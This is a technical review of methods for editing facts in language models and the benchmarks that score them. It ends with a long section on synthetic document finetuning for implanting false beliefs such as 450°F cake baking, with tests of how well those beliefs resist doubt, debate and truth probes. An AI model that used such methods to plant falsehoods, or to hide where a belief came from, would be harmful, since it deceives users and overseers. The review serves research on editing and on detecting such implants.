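ROME's key comes from the subject's name, so questions about the tower's location and its architect share one key whenever the prompt names the tower first. Any update that changes the value for one question makes the same change for the other. Neither $C$ nor AlphaEdit's projection can prevent this, because both protect only keys that differ from the edited one.

Whether the architect changes too depends on the value. In principle, a new value could change only what the model uses to answer questions about location. But ROME's $v_*$ is calculated only to make "Rome" likely and to preserve the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so the calculation doesn't require the architect to stay the same.

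Editing one fact about a subject can also change the model's answers about that subject's other relations. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this over-generalising in *Relation Also Knows* (2025). In their example, ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus from German to British, and the edited model then also gives British answers to questions about his wife and other relationships. The standard neighbourhood score can't detect this because it is measured on other subjects with the same relation. Liu and colleagues added a test to CounterFact that covers other relations of the edited subject.

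They then repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, adding noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest effects were at the last token of the relation, with MLP blocks active from the early layers up to the middle and later ones. ROME edits an earlier layer at an earlier token, before the model has processed the relation.

An earlier variant of ROME, in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024), used the relation instead of the subject as the key. RETS, from Liu and colleagues, edits an MLP block in the middle-to-late layers at the relation's last token, where the hidden state can contain information about both subject and relation. On its own, this change only shifts which other facts an edit affects. The keys for "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and the same sentence about another footballer are now similar, so editing one person's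 citizenship also changes other people's. RETS therefore adds a term that pushes such keys apart when it computes the weight change.

RETS beat the best comparable editors by over 30% on the new test, and Liu and colleagues describe its other scores as competitive. The choice of location again rests on causal tracing, so the finding of Hase and colleagues applies here too. The improvement is evidence that the edit works at that token and layer, but weaker evidence that the relation's facts are stored there. The edit is also closer to the answer, and Meng and colleagues found that edits at tokens after the subject carried over poorly to rephrased prompts or spread to other subjects. Tests for these two problems are therefore especially important for any editor of this kind.

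## Whether an edit reaches other wordings and consequences

An edit can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" while changing few of the other answers that should change with it. The usual scores for efficacy, paraphrases and locality can miss this, so later tests also measure portability, the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the new fact but ask about something else.

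| Score | Example after the edit | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is located in | The model may write "Rome" after any mention of the tower |
| Paraphrase | Where can visitors find the Eiffel Tower? | The question still names the tower, and the answer is still "Rome" |
| Locality | The Louvre is located in | Other facts about the tower, such as its architect, may have changed |
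| Portability | What language do people speak around the Eiffel Tower? | "Italian" may come from a loose association with Rome |

A model that wrote "Rome" whenever the tower's name appeared would pass the first three tests.

### Facts connected to the edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts related to an edit. It contains 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations turn each edit into about 19 to 27 questions.

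One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the accuracy of three editors on GPT-2 for four of the six kinds of question, averaged over the three sets of facts.

| Kind of question | What should hold after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
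| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two kinds of test check that the edit also works for "Prince Roger Nelson" and that the model still names Prince's existing sister. Accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8% in every setting. The methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66% across all six kinds.

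These scores are low even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question and left out questions that relied on facts the model didn't know before the edit. Counting only successful edits makes editors harder to compare, because an editor that fails on difficult edits is then tested only on the easier ones. For this reason, Park and Jo, who used the benchmark on diffusion models, declined to draw strong conclusions about related facts. Scores also seem to depend heavily on the choice of questions. Cao and colleagues reported a score of zero for ROME on GPT-2 XL when the question described the subject indirectly, as in the third row.

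Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts to update, which would make the Eiffel Tower hard to edit consistently.

An alternative to editing the weights is to put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. For popular subjects on LLaMA, accuracy on logical generalization was 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with the prompt, and accuracy on facts that should stay the same was 20.6% with ROME and 78.0% with the prompt. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, which means that much of the failure comes from how ROME changes the weights.

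When an edit fails to spread, the model usually avoids the question or gives a different wrong answer instead of the old one. Among 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5% gave the original object, 45% avoided answering (for example by calling the answer "a mystery"), and 34.5% were wrong in some other way or unrelated to the question.

Reversed questions are a special case of logical generalization. ROME changes what the model computes at the name "Eiffel Tower", but a reversed question such as "Which famous iron structure stands in Rome?" doesn't contain that name. A fair test needs a relation with a clear reverse, such as sibling or spouse, because a question like "Which landmark is in Rome?" can be answered correctly with "the Colosseum" with or without the edit. The test should also compare edited facts with facts the model learned in training, since Calderon and colleagues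 found that even unedited models recall facts less well in reverse.

### Questions with several steps

A multi-hop question requires the model to combine facts. If an edit moves the tower to Rome, a model asked for the official language of the country where the tower stands has to go from the tower to Rome, then to Italy, then to Italian. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests edits with such questions. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one part of the benchmark has 1,000 cases for each of two, three and four steps, and another has 1,868 cases based on facts that changed over time. Each case asks the same question in three wordings.

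On the real changes, models edited with every method except finetuning answered questions about the edited facts almost perfectly. Accuracy on the multi-hop questions was still far below unedited GPT-J's. It improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, which *MQuAKE* suggests is because edited models have difficulty using the new fact internally. Accuracy fell further as more facts were edited at once.

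A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model used the edit. A model that still places the tower in Paris will correctly say that it is in Europe. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore also checks every intermediate answer, which works only if the model writes out its steps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests each step separately as well as the full question. It also separates 240 cases where the edited fact comes first from 359 where it comes second, since the position determines whether the question names the edited subject.

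#### Subjects that the question doesn't name

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, trace many multi-hop failures to these unnamed subjects. In one of their examples, the model has to work out Mark Trumbo's sport before it can recall which country the sport comes from, so the sport is an implicit subject. In their account, an implicit subject acts through query neurons, which are MLP neurons that activate value neurons in later layers. The value neurons contribute the information for the answer.

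To test this, they switched off the 100 strongest query neurons in each of two GPT-J layers. The model's performance on two-step questions fell by 46.2% for one layer and 61.9% for the other, and the number of active value neurons in three nearby layers fell from 77 to 17. Their editor, ACE, ranks the layers by how much their query and value neurons contribute. It then uses multi-hop prompts to edit the value neurons in deeper layers, and makes a matching edit to the query neurons in earlier layers. ACE calculates the weight changes with PMET, a variant of MEMIT.

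The table gives accuracy on single-step questions about the edited fact and average accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. The researchers kept only cases that the unedited models could answer.

| Editor | GPT-J, single-step | GPT-J, multi-hop | Qwen3-8B, single-step | Qwen3-8B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 98.4 | 3.5 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 28.8 |
| MEMIT | 62.8 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 18.7 |
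| PMET | 81.6 | 37.0 | 75.6 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 99.8 | 46.5 | 99.4 | 58.2 |

Yang and colleagues report that ACE beats PMET by 9.44 percentage points on GPT-J and 37.46 on Qwen3-8B. The gains over the strongest competitor on each model are smaller, at 7.9 points over MEMIT on GPT-J and 29.5 over ROME on Qwen3-8B. On GPT-J, MEMIT did better than ACE on questions that involved only one edited fact, scoring 64.3% against 45.3%.

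Part of ACE's advantage probably has nothing to do with implicit subjects. ROME and MEMIT often failed on the single-step question here, although they rarely do in other tests on GPT-J, and a model that hasn't learned the new fact can't reason from it. But learning the fact isn't enough, as the finetuning results show. ACE's edits to query layers and value layers both help. On Qwen3-8B, its multi-hop accuracy fell from 58.2% to 45.3% when the researchers skipped the three most important query layers, and to 34.7% when they skipped the two most important value layers.

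The evidence for the exact locations is weaker. Yang and colleagues chose the layers by running the model on all the multi-hop questions in the dataset, so the choice was not independent of the test. They also place GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers.

### Problems with the scores

Even the efficacy score can overstate an edit's success. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while testing the next one. Suppose the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model's first word is "Illinois". The evaluator marks this word wrong, then supplies "Massachusetts" before testing the next word. The model can now easily produce "Institute of Technology" and get three of the four words right. In ordinary use, it would continue from "Illinois" and name the wrong university.

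*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with ordinary generation and kept the rest of the evaluation the same. Every editor scored lower with ordinary generation, and the weaker editors' scores fell the most.

Locality scores have the same problem. Liu and colleagues divided questions by whether unedited Llama 3 gave an answer consistent with the dataset. With teacher forcing, it got 40.6% of the answer tokens right on the consistent questions and 37.6% on the others, so the score hardly depended on whether the model could answer correctly without that help. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, as they also did, avoids this problem because it gives the model none of the answer, but it doesn't show whether a change was wanted. The tower's country, for example, should change after the edit, so someone still has to decide which questions belong in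 a locality test.

#### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing methods may succeed by finding shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack finds a tiny change to an input that makes a model give a chosen output. In one example, they edited a model to give English instead of French as the first language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also edited with the negated sentence and tested with the ordinary one.

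The study tested nine editors on two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the edit's target word, such as "English", after being edited with AlphaEdit. Lower scores are better in the second and fourth columns of figures.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
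| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

The word "not" made surprisingly little difference on the first two datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, every editor on Llama 3 produced the target less than 10% of the time when a negated question was asked after an ordinary edit, so Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for that dataset.

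How these editors work explains part of the result. The editor computes the same key for both sentences because "is" and "is not" come after the name, and the editing objective doesn't reward a value that makes the answer depend on those later words.

The main results don't show how unedited Llama 3 handles negation. If it also continues "is not" with "French", the weakness may predate the edit. The sentence could also truthfully continue "not English but French", so a strong association between a name and a language isn't always a mistake.

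In their other test, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT made the model produce the new answer 93.4% of the time, but the model judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. On MQuAKE the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. A score this far below 50% suggests that the model usually rejects the edited fact. This might happen if the model uses separate components for true-or-false questions, as in the experiments of Elhelo and colleagues.

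The correct answer to every statement in this test is "true", so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any statement would score well. This may have happened with EMMET, another editor, which produced the new answer on MQuAKE only 38.2% of the time but scored 74.1% on the statements. The test should also include false statements, such as one placing the tower in Berlin.

#### Dependence on the original text

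Paraphrase tests reword the question, but an edit may also depend on the surrounding text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, studied editors that train a model to predict the next words of a passage. They found that the model often failed to recall a fact from the passage until the prompt included the text that had preceded it. If a passage first described a plan to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and then gave its new location, the trained model might need the description of the plan to answer "Rome".

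Zhou and colleagues argue that gradient-based training causes this by tying the new fact to the combined representation of everything before it. Their method, COIN, encourages the model to learn from the nearby words instead, and it reduced this dependence by 45.2%. ROME addresses a related problem by averaging its key over many random opening texts, but it accepts only a short fact, not a passage.

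### Whether the old fact is gone

A model edited to answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" may still contain the original answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* tested this by trying to recover original answers from models edited with ROME and MEMIT. Its mask sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero. The researchers trained one mask for each combination of editor and model, using 3,000 CounterFact edits. Training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. The researchers tested the masks on 1,700 other edits involving the same ten relations.

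| Editor and model | Weights removed from the matrix | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, new edits | Original top answer restored, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
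| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The results on new edits matter most. The mask was not trained on these facts and can only remove weights, so the information needed to restore the old answers must have survived the edits. This is less surprising for ROME, which changes only one matrix.

When an edit overrode the old answer in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the same layer normally pushes towards the original one. Attention in later layers amplified this signal, while the later MLP blocks behaved much as they did for unedited facts. Llama showed a weaker version of the pattern, with attention rising mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the extra attention in both models.

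When the researchers kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed, but more than a third still succeeded, so some edits must work another way.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that edits don't reach related facts because they suppress the model's old knowledge and leave it in the model unchanged. This fits the cases where an edited model returns to "Paris" when the question changes. It doesn't explain most of the failures in RippleEdits, where the original object accounted for only 20.5–27% of the wrong answers after ROME edits. In the other cases, the edit seems to have disturbed the related fact without replacing it with the right one.

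### Edits without one correct outcome

All of these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit. This is reasonable for the tower's country, since an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome implies that it is in Italy. But the edit doesn't determine whether someone moved the tower to Rome or Gustave Eiffel's company built it there.

Both accounts keep some of what the model knew and give up the rest. If someone moved the tower, it could still have been the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, but the model must add an event in which workers took apart and rebuilt a huge iron structure. If the company built it in Rome, no move is needed, but the history of the fair and more than a century of Paris's history change. Hase and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Lewis's proposal to choose the possible world most similar to our own. This doesn't settle the question,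 because people can reasonably disagree about whether one strange event or a long altered history is the smaller change.

Nobody can list all the consequences of more extreme edits. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should believe about the Apollo missions if the moon is made of cheese. The astronauts might have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, but other explanations are possible. Such edits are good tests of whether a tool can change any belief, but their correct results are also the hardest to specify.

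This problem also affects existing benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues give the example that Prince's mother should stay the same when an edit gives him a new sibling, Carminowe. But under one of their own rules for the benchmark, a person's mother is also the mother of that person's sibling. By that rule, Prince would get Carminowe's mother. Carminowe could just as well get Prince's mother, or the two could be half-brothers. A manual check found all of 200 sampled questions to be sound, but it checked whether the subjects and objects were of the right type, not whether the answers followed from the edit.

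Some answers that the benchmark counts as wrong may be reasonable, because saying that the answer is unknown is better than guessing when the edit doesn't determine it. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in GPT-3's prompt, the model avoided answering 49% of a sample of logical generalization questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA.

#### A world with known answers

Hase and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing a world with fixed rules. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on sentences containing 100,000 facts, adapted from Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affected the probability of each occupation. Because the researchers had set these rules, they could use a Bayesian model to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after an edit:

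$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Suppose 80% of people who went to school A are architects, compared with 10% of people who went to school B. If an edit makes the reasoner certain that someone went to B instead of A, the probability it assigns to that person being an architect should fall from 80% to 10%.

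In one experiment, researchers edited a transformer by finetuning a rank-one change to its MLP weights. The model always learned the edited fact, but when a connected fact should have changed too, its accuracy on that fact fell from 97% before the edit to 1% afterwards. For example, it learned that Grace Stone Coates had gone to a different university, but it didn't change her occupation or accept the statement about her new university as true.

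The correct answer is clear only because of how the researchers built this world. The formula leaves out sentences that state the person's job, since in this world they add nothing once the school is known. In real life, someone who had often read that Coates was a film producer would be unlikely to decide she was a politician after learning where she had studied. Hase and colleagues also note that such a small model lacks some basic logical abilities and a larger one might do better.

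#### Telling the failures apart

Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons why an edit might not spread: the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the many different people who wrote its training text. Putting the new fact in the prompt helps to separate the first reason from the other two. If the model answers that people around the Eiffel Tower speak Italian when the prompt places the tower in Rome, but answers French after a weight edit, the editing method is at fault. If it answers wrongly both times, the model may be unable to make the inference.

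Neither result matters for a question that the edit leaves open, such as whether someone moved the tower. For such a question, a test could accept either account but require the model to stick to it. The model would be inconsistent if it described the tower's journey from Paris in one answer and its original construction in Rome in the next. A user who wants a particular account has to include it in the edit, which takes more than a subject, a relation and an object.

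## Writing a fact by training on documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that present a story as true, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, with a particular account of how it got there. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the prompt.

### From a narrative to a training set

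SDF starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences. In one of Slocum and colleagues' narratives, traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The narrative names the discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and describes a hedge fund that used the effect to improve its predictions. A narrative about the Eiffel Tower could describe how Italy bought it in 1925, workers rebuilt it beside the Tiber, and a park now fills its old site in Paris. These details answer questions that the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) leaves open, but only those the writer thought of.

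A language model then turns the narrative into documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, suggests ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. Revision helped mainly by making the documents agree with the narrative and state its claims more directly, and much less by making them look more realistic.

For each fact, the researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank change to add to them.

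The researchers tested the effect of document variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and varying the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Much like the weight edits in the previous section, training only on paraphrases of the narrative produced the right direct answer but fewer of the fact's consequences.

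#### The tag and the web text

A model trained only on documents about one claim tends to mention the claim where it doesn't belong. One false claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous support from an FDA committee. A model trained on it could bring up Relyvrio when a user asked about careers in health policy. In its training data, predicting a mention of the drug was nearly always right.

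Web text reduces this bias by giving the model many documents about other things. The researchers also started every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they excluded from the training loss. The model can then learn to mention the claim after the tag, which never appears in ordinary conversations. Together, the web text and the tag made unwanted mentions much rarer, though still somewhat more common than in the original model.

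The training left other traces. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does. In a small Qwen model trained without the tag, the hidden states for unrelated text also shifted towards the implanted topic. The researchers found this by averaging the shift and turning it into words with Patchscopes. Someone with copies of a model from before and after training might therefore discover what was written into it without knowing what to look for.

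### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation. The table shows tests for the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

| Part | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
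| Generality | Causal implication | Describe heat safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Generality | Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from assumptions | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |
| Robustness | Instruction to doubt | Answer from first principles after being told that recent training included something false |
| Robustness | Critique | Find the error in a text that recommends 450°F |
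| Robustness | Debate | Defend the answer over four turns against another language model |
| Internal representation | Truth probe | Check whether a probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false |

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts had four levels of plausibility. Five concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Five concerned earlier events, such as Kansas voters approving a 2022 amendment that they actually rejected. Five were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The other nine were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

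For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each narrative into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as a subject, an old object and a new object.

#### What spread and what held

Models given the facts through prompting or SDF also used them in related tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. When a user asked for help with a trading algorithm, the SDF model and the prompted model both built the invented Fibonacci effect into their plans. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, both cited the effect, but the AlphaEdit model gave only general arguments for each side. SDF also worked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all its documents were in English.

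Prompted models abandoned the facts much more easily than SDF models when challenged. When told to doubt its training, the model prompted with the Kansas story answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model still gave the false result, 52% to 48%. In debates, SDF models often defended the claim with details from the narrative, while prompted models often gave it up.

Documents changed the models' answers more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models gave up the implanted fact much more often. But for most types of fact, a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far in the other direction, so SDF facts don't seem unusually weak here. This sensitivity to documents helps a user who wants to correct the model through its prompt, but a model with internet access might also go back to saying the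 Eiffel Tower is in Paris after reading almost any page about it.

#### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would notice the contradictions if it had longer to think. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to question its knowledge. They varied the number of reasoning steps, the requested depth of analysis and the time they told it to imagine having, from five seconds to a working day. They also forced it to use exact numbers of reasoning tokens.

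None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the facts. One of Qwen's answers included 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F. The models switched positions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The tests stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model mostly repeated itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs. If so, the result reflects how this model reasons more than how consistent the implanted facts are with its other knowledge.

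### Plausibility

The egregious facts were the hardest to implant. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prompting and SDF both did poorly on egregious facts when the model saw the true and false narratives side by side and had to say which was more likely.

The probability that the original model assigns to a false claim partly predicts how well SDF will work. This probability was measured with multiple-choice questions that had one true and one false option. Across the 24 facts, it explained about 60% of the variation in most of the belief scores after training. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the scores less well.

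Less plausible facts also need more text. Models usually began to give the false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but for egregious facts, adding more documents continued to help. For one such fact, a fictitious programming convention, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 and kept the amount of training the same.

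The success with events after the cutoff is weaker evidence that SDF can overwrite a fact. The original model had never learned what happened, and it often favoured the false version even before the SDF training. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a version in which they never happened could seem more likely. The Kansas vote and Roman concrete examples are closer to changing where a model believes the Eiffel Tower is.

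Warnings in the documents had surprisingly little effect. The researchers added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false, and in another version they also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief only in the egregious facts, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. The belief did not form when the model was trained on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. The model may have learned to play a role in those conversations without changing its ordinary answers.

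### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on the hidden states of each edited model, because a probe fitted before the edit might no longer have worked. They trained each probe with 200 statements unrelated to the implanted fact. After either prompting or SDF, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

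Prompted models passed this test but stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so the standard probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim the model is temporarily following. When the researchers told the models to doubt themselves before applying the probe, its score fell further for prompted models than for models trained with SDF.

Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B with SDF and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Including implanted truths kept the probes from succeeding just by recognising synthetic training data. The probes still detected most of the false facts, but they missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier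 events.

Neither outcome establishes what the model believes. A probe that detects a false fact may be detecting something about the documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into more interpretable features, and found that one probe relied partly on features that represent how normal or unusual something is. The surprised tone of the documents could explain this.

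An implanted fact that escapes detection may still differ from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues describe such facts as linearly indistinguishable from true ones, but their test only shows that a direction learned from the other 59 topics doesn't detect the implanted fact in this one, and a different direction might still detect it.

### Fairness of the comparison

AlphaEdit is designed for short facts, and the narratives didn't fit its format well. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and subject makes the claim clear but also mixes more information into the key that the editor uses. Making more edits per claim didn't consistently improve the results. The experiment therefore shows that AlphaEdit was poor at writing narratives, but it doesn't show that AlphaEdit would fail to change the tower's city.

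Slocum and colleagues also say that AlphaEdit changes the first matrix of the MLP block, although Fang and colleagues designed it to change the second. This may just be a slip in the description, but if it isn't, they tested a different editor.

The small size of AlphaEdit's weight change probably doesn't explain its poor results. SDF also worked with a rank-one LoRA change, as long as training went through the documents ten times instead of once. LoRA normally changes many matrices, so this is still a larger change than a ROME edit. But the result suggests that what the model has to learn from the training text matters more than the rank of the update.

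Claude also had several roles in the experiment. It wrote the prompts and most of the documents, argued against the edited models and graded their answers. If $n_{\text{new}}$ answers follow the implanted claim and $n_{\text{old}}$ follow the original fact, the score is

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}$$

The score leaves out ambiguous answers, but the judge's instructions for identifying them differed between tests. In practical tasks, the judge had to mark any doubtful answer as ambiguous. In questions about causal implications, it generally had to count an answer that didn't mention the false claim as following the original fact. Suppose 20 of 100 answers use 450°F, 10 use 350°F and 70 give no temperature. The score would be 67% under the rule for practical tasks and 20% under the other. Scores can therefore be compared between methods on the same test, but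 not between tests.

It is also unclear what the tests measure. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some earlier SDF results, argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. The gravity example fits this view, because the model applied the law in one setting and rejected it in another.

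Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF only teaches a model to pretend. They told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model used the subtle claims and those about earlier events much less often than the SDF models did. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, but it doesn't show that the original fact is gone. It would be useful to also try to recover "350°F" from the changed weights, as was done with masks to recover old answers after ROME edits.

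### Cost and side effects

SDF is an expensive way to make a simple correction. The documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, and the 70-billion-parameter model then had to train on them. AlphaEdit needs no documents about the new fact. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit took about six hours to process 1,000 examples on one H100 GPU, or roughly 22 seconds each.

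Training on documents is also less precise than a ROME edit, because training on so much text changes the model in ways that are hard to predict. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether training on false documents affects a model's general sense of what exists. They asked models to complete sentences about whether things like Hogwarts or the invented Ondari River were real or fictional. They then subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones, so a perfect score is 1.

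Models trained on a single false fact with SDF lost much of this ability, while their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. A neighbourhood test could also easily miss this kind of damage, because a model could still place the Louvre in Paris after becoming more likely to accept that an invented museum exists.

SDF can teach more than isolated facts. Anthropic has used it to help align its Claude models, training them on documents that reflect the principles in Claude's constitution. Anthropic reports that this step, along with two other kinds of training, lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training data. This is evidence that documents can change how a model acts, but it doesn't show that the model stored any particular claim in them as a fact.

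#### One model for many facts

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts. Before each document, the prompt stated its fact inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any new statement in the tag as its own knowledge. A user could then undo the change by removing the statement, as with an ordinary prompt.

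On simple questions about new facts, the original Qwen3-8B used the fact without attributing it to the prompt in 9% of answers. This rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and was 86% after training on 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it often used the fact but said it came from the prompt, which many users would prefer.

Events after the cutoff were the easiest facts for ordinary SDF but were difficult for this method. The model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to attribute them to the prompt. The facts also held up less well than those from ordinary SDF when a user challenged them.

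Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, but the reward closely matched the measure of belief, so they warn that the increase may not reflect deeper belief.

They also used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the hidden states. The original model's hidden states contained more of these words when the tag held a false fact. After training, the counts for false facts in the tag looked like those for true ones. But the model might have learned to stop checking statements inside the tag without coming to believe them. The same false statements still produced more of these words outside the tag, which would fit this explanation.

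### More data for editing and unlearning

Luo and colleagues studied what happens to other methods as the amount of data grows. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, meaning one designed to remove knowledge. Both can be described as minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta';Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,L_{\text{pres}}(\theta';Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta',\theta)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the change. The first term is small when the model gives the desired answers to the questions in $Q^+$. The second penalises changes to its answers in $Q^-$, and the third penalises large changes to the weights. In editing, the desired answer is a new fact, while in unlearning it is normally neutral. In these experiments, however, ReLearn also had to teach a new answer, so the results compare two algorithms more than two goals.

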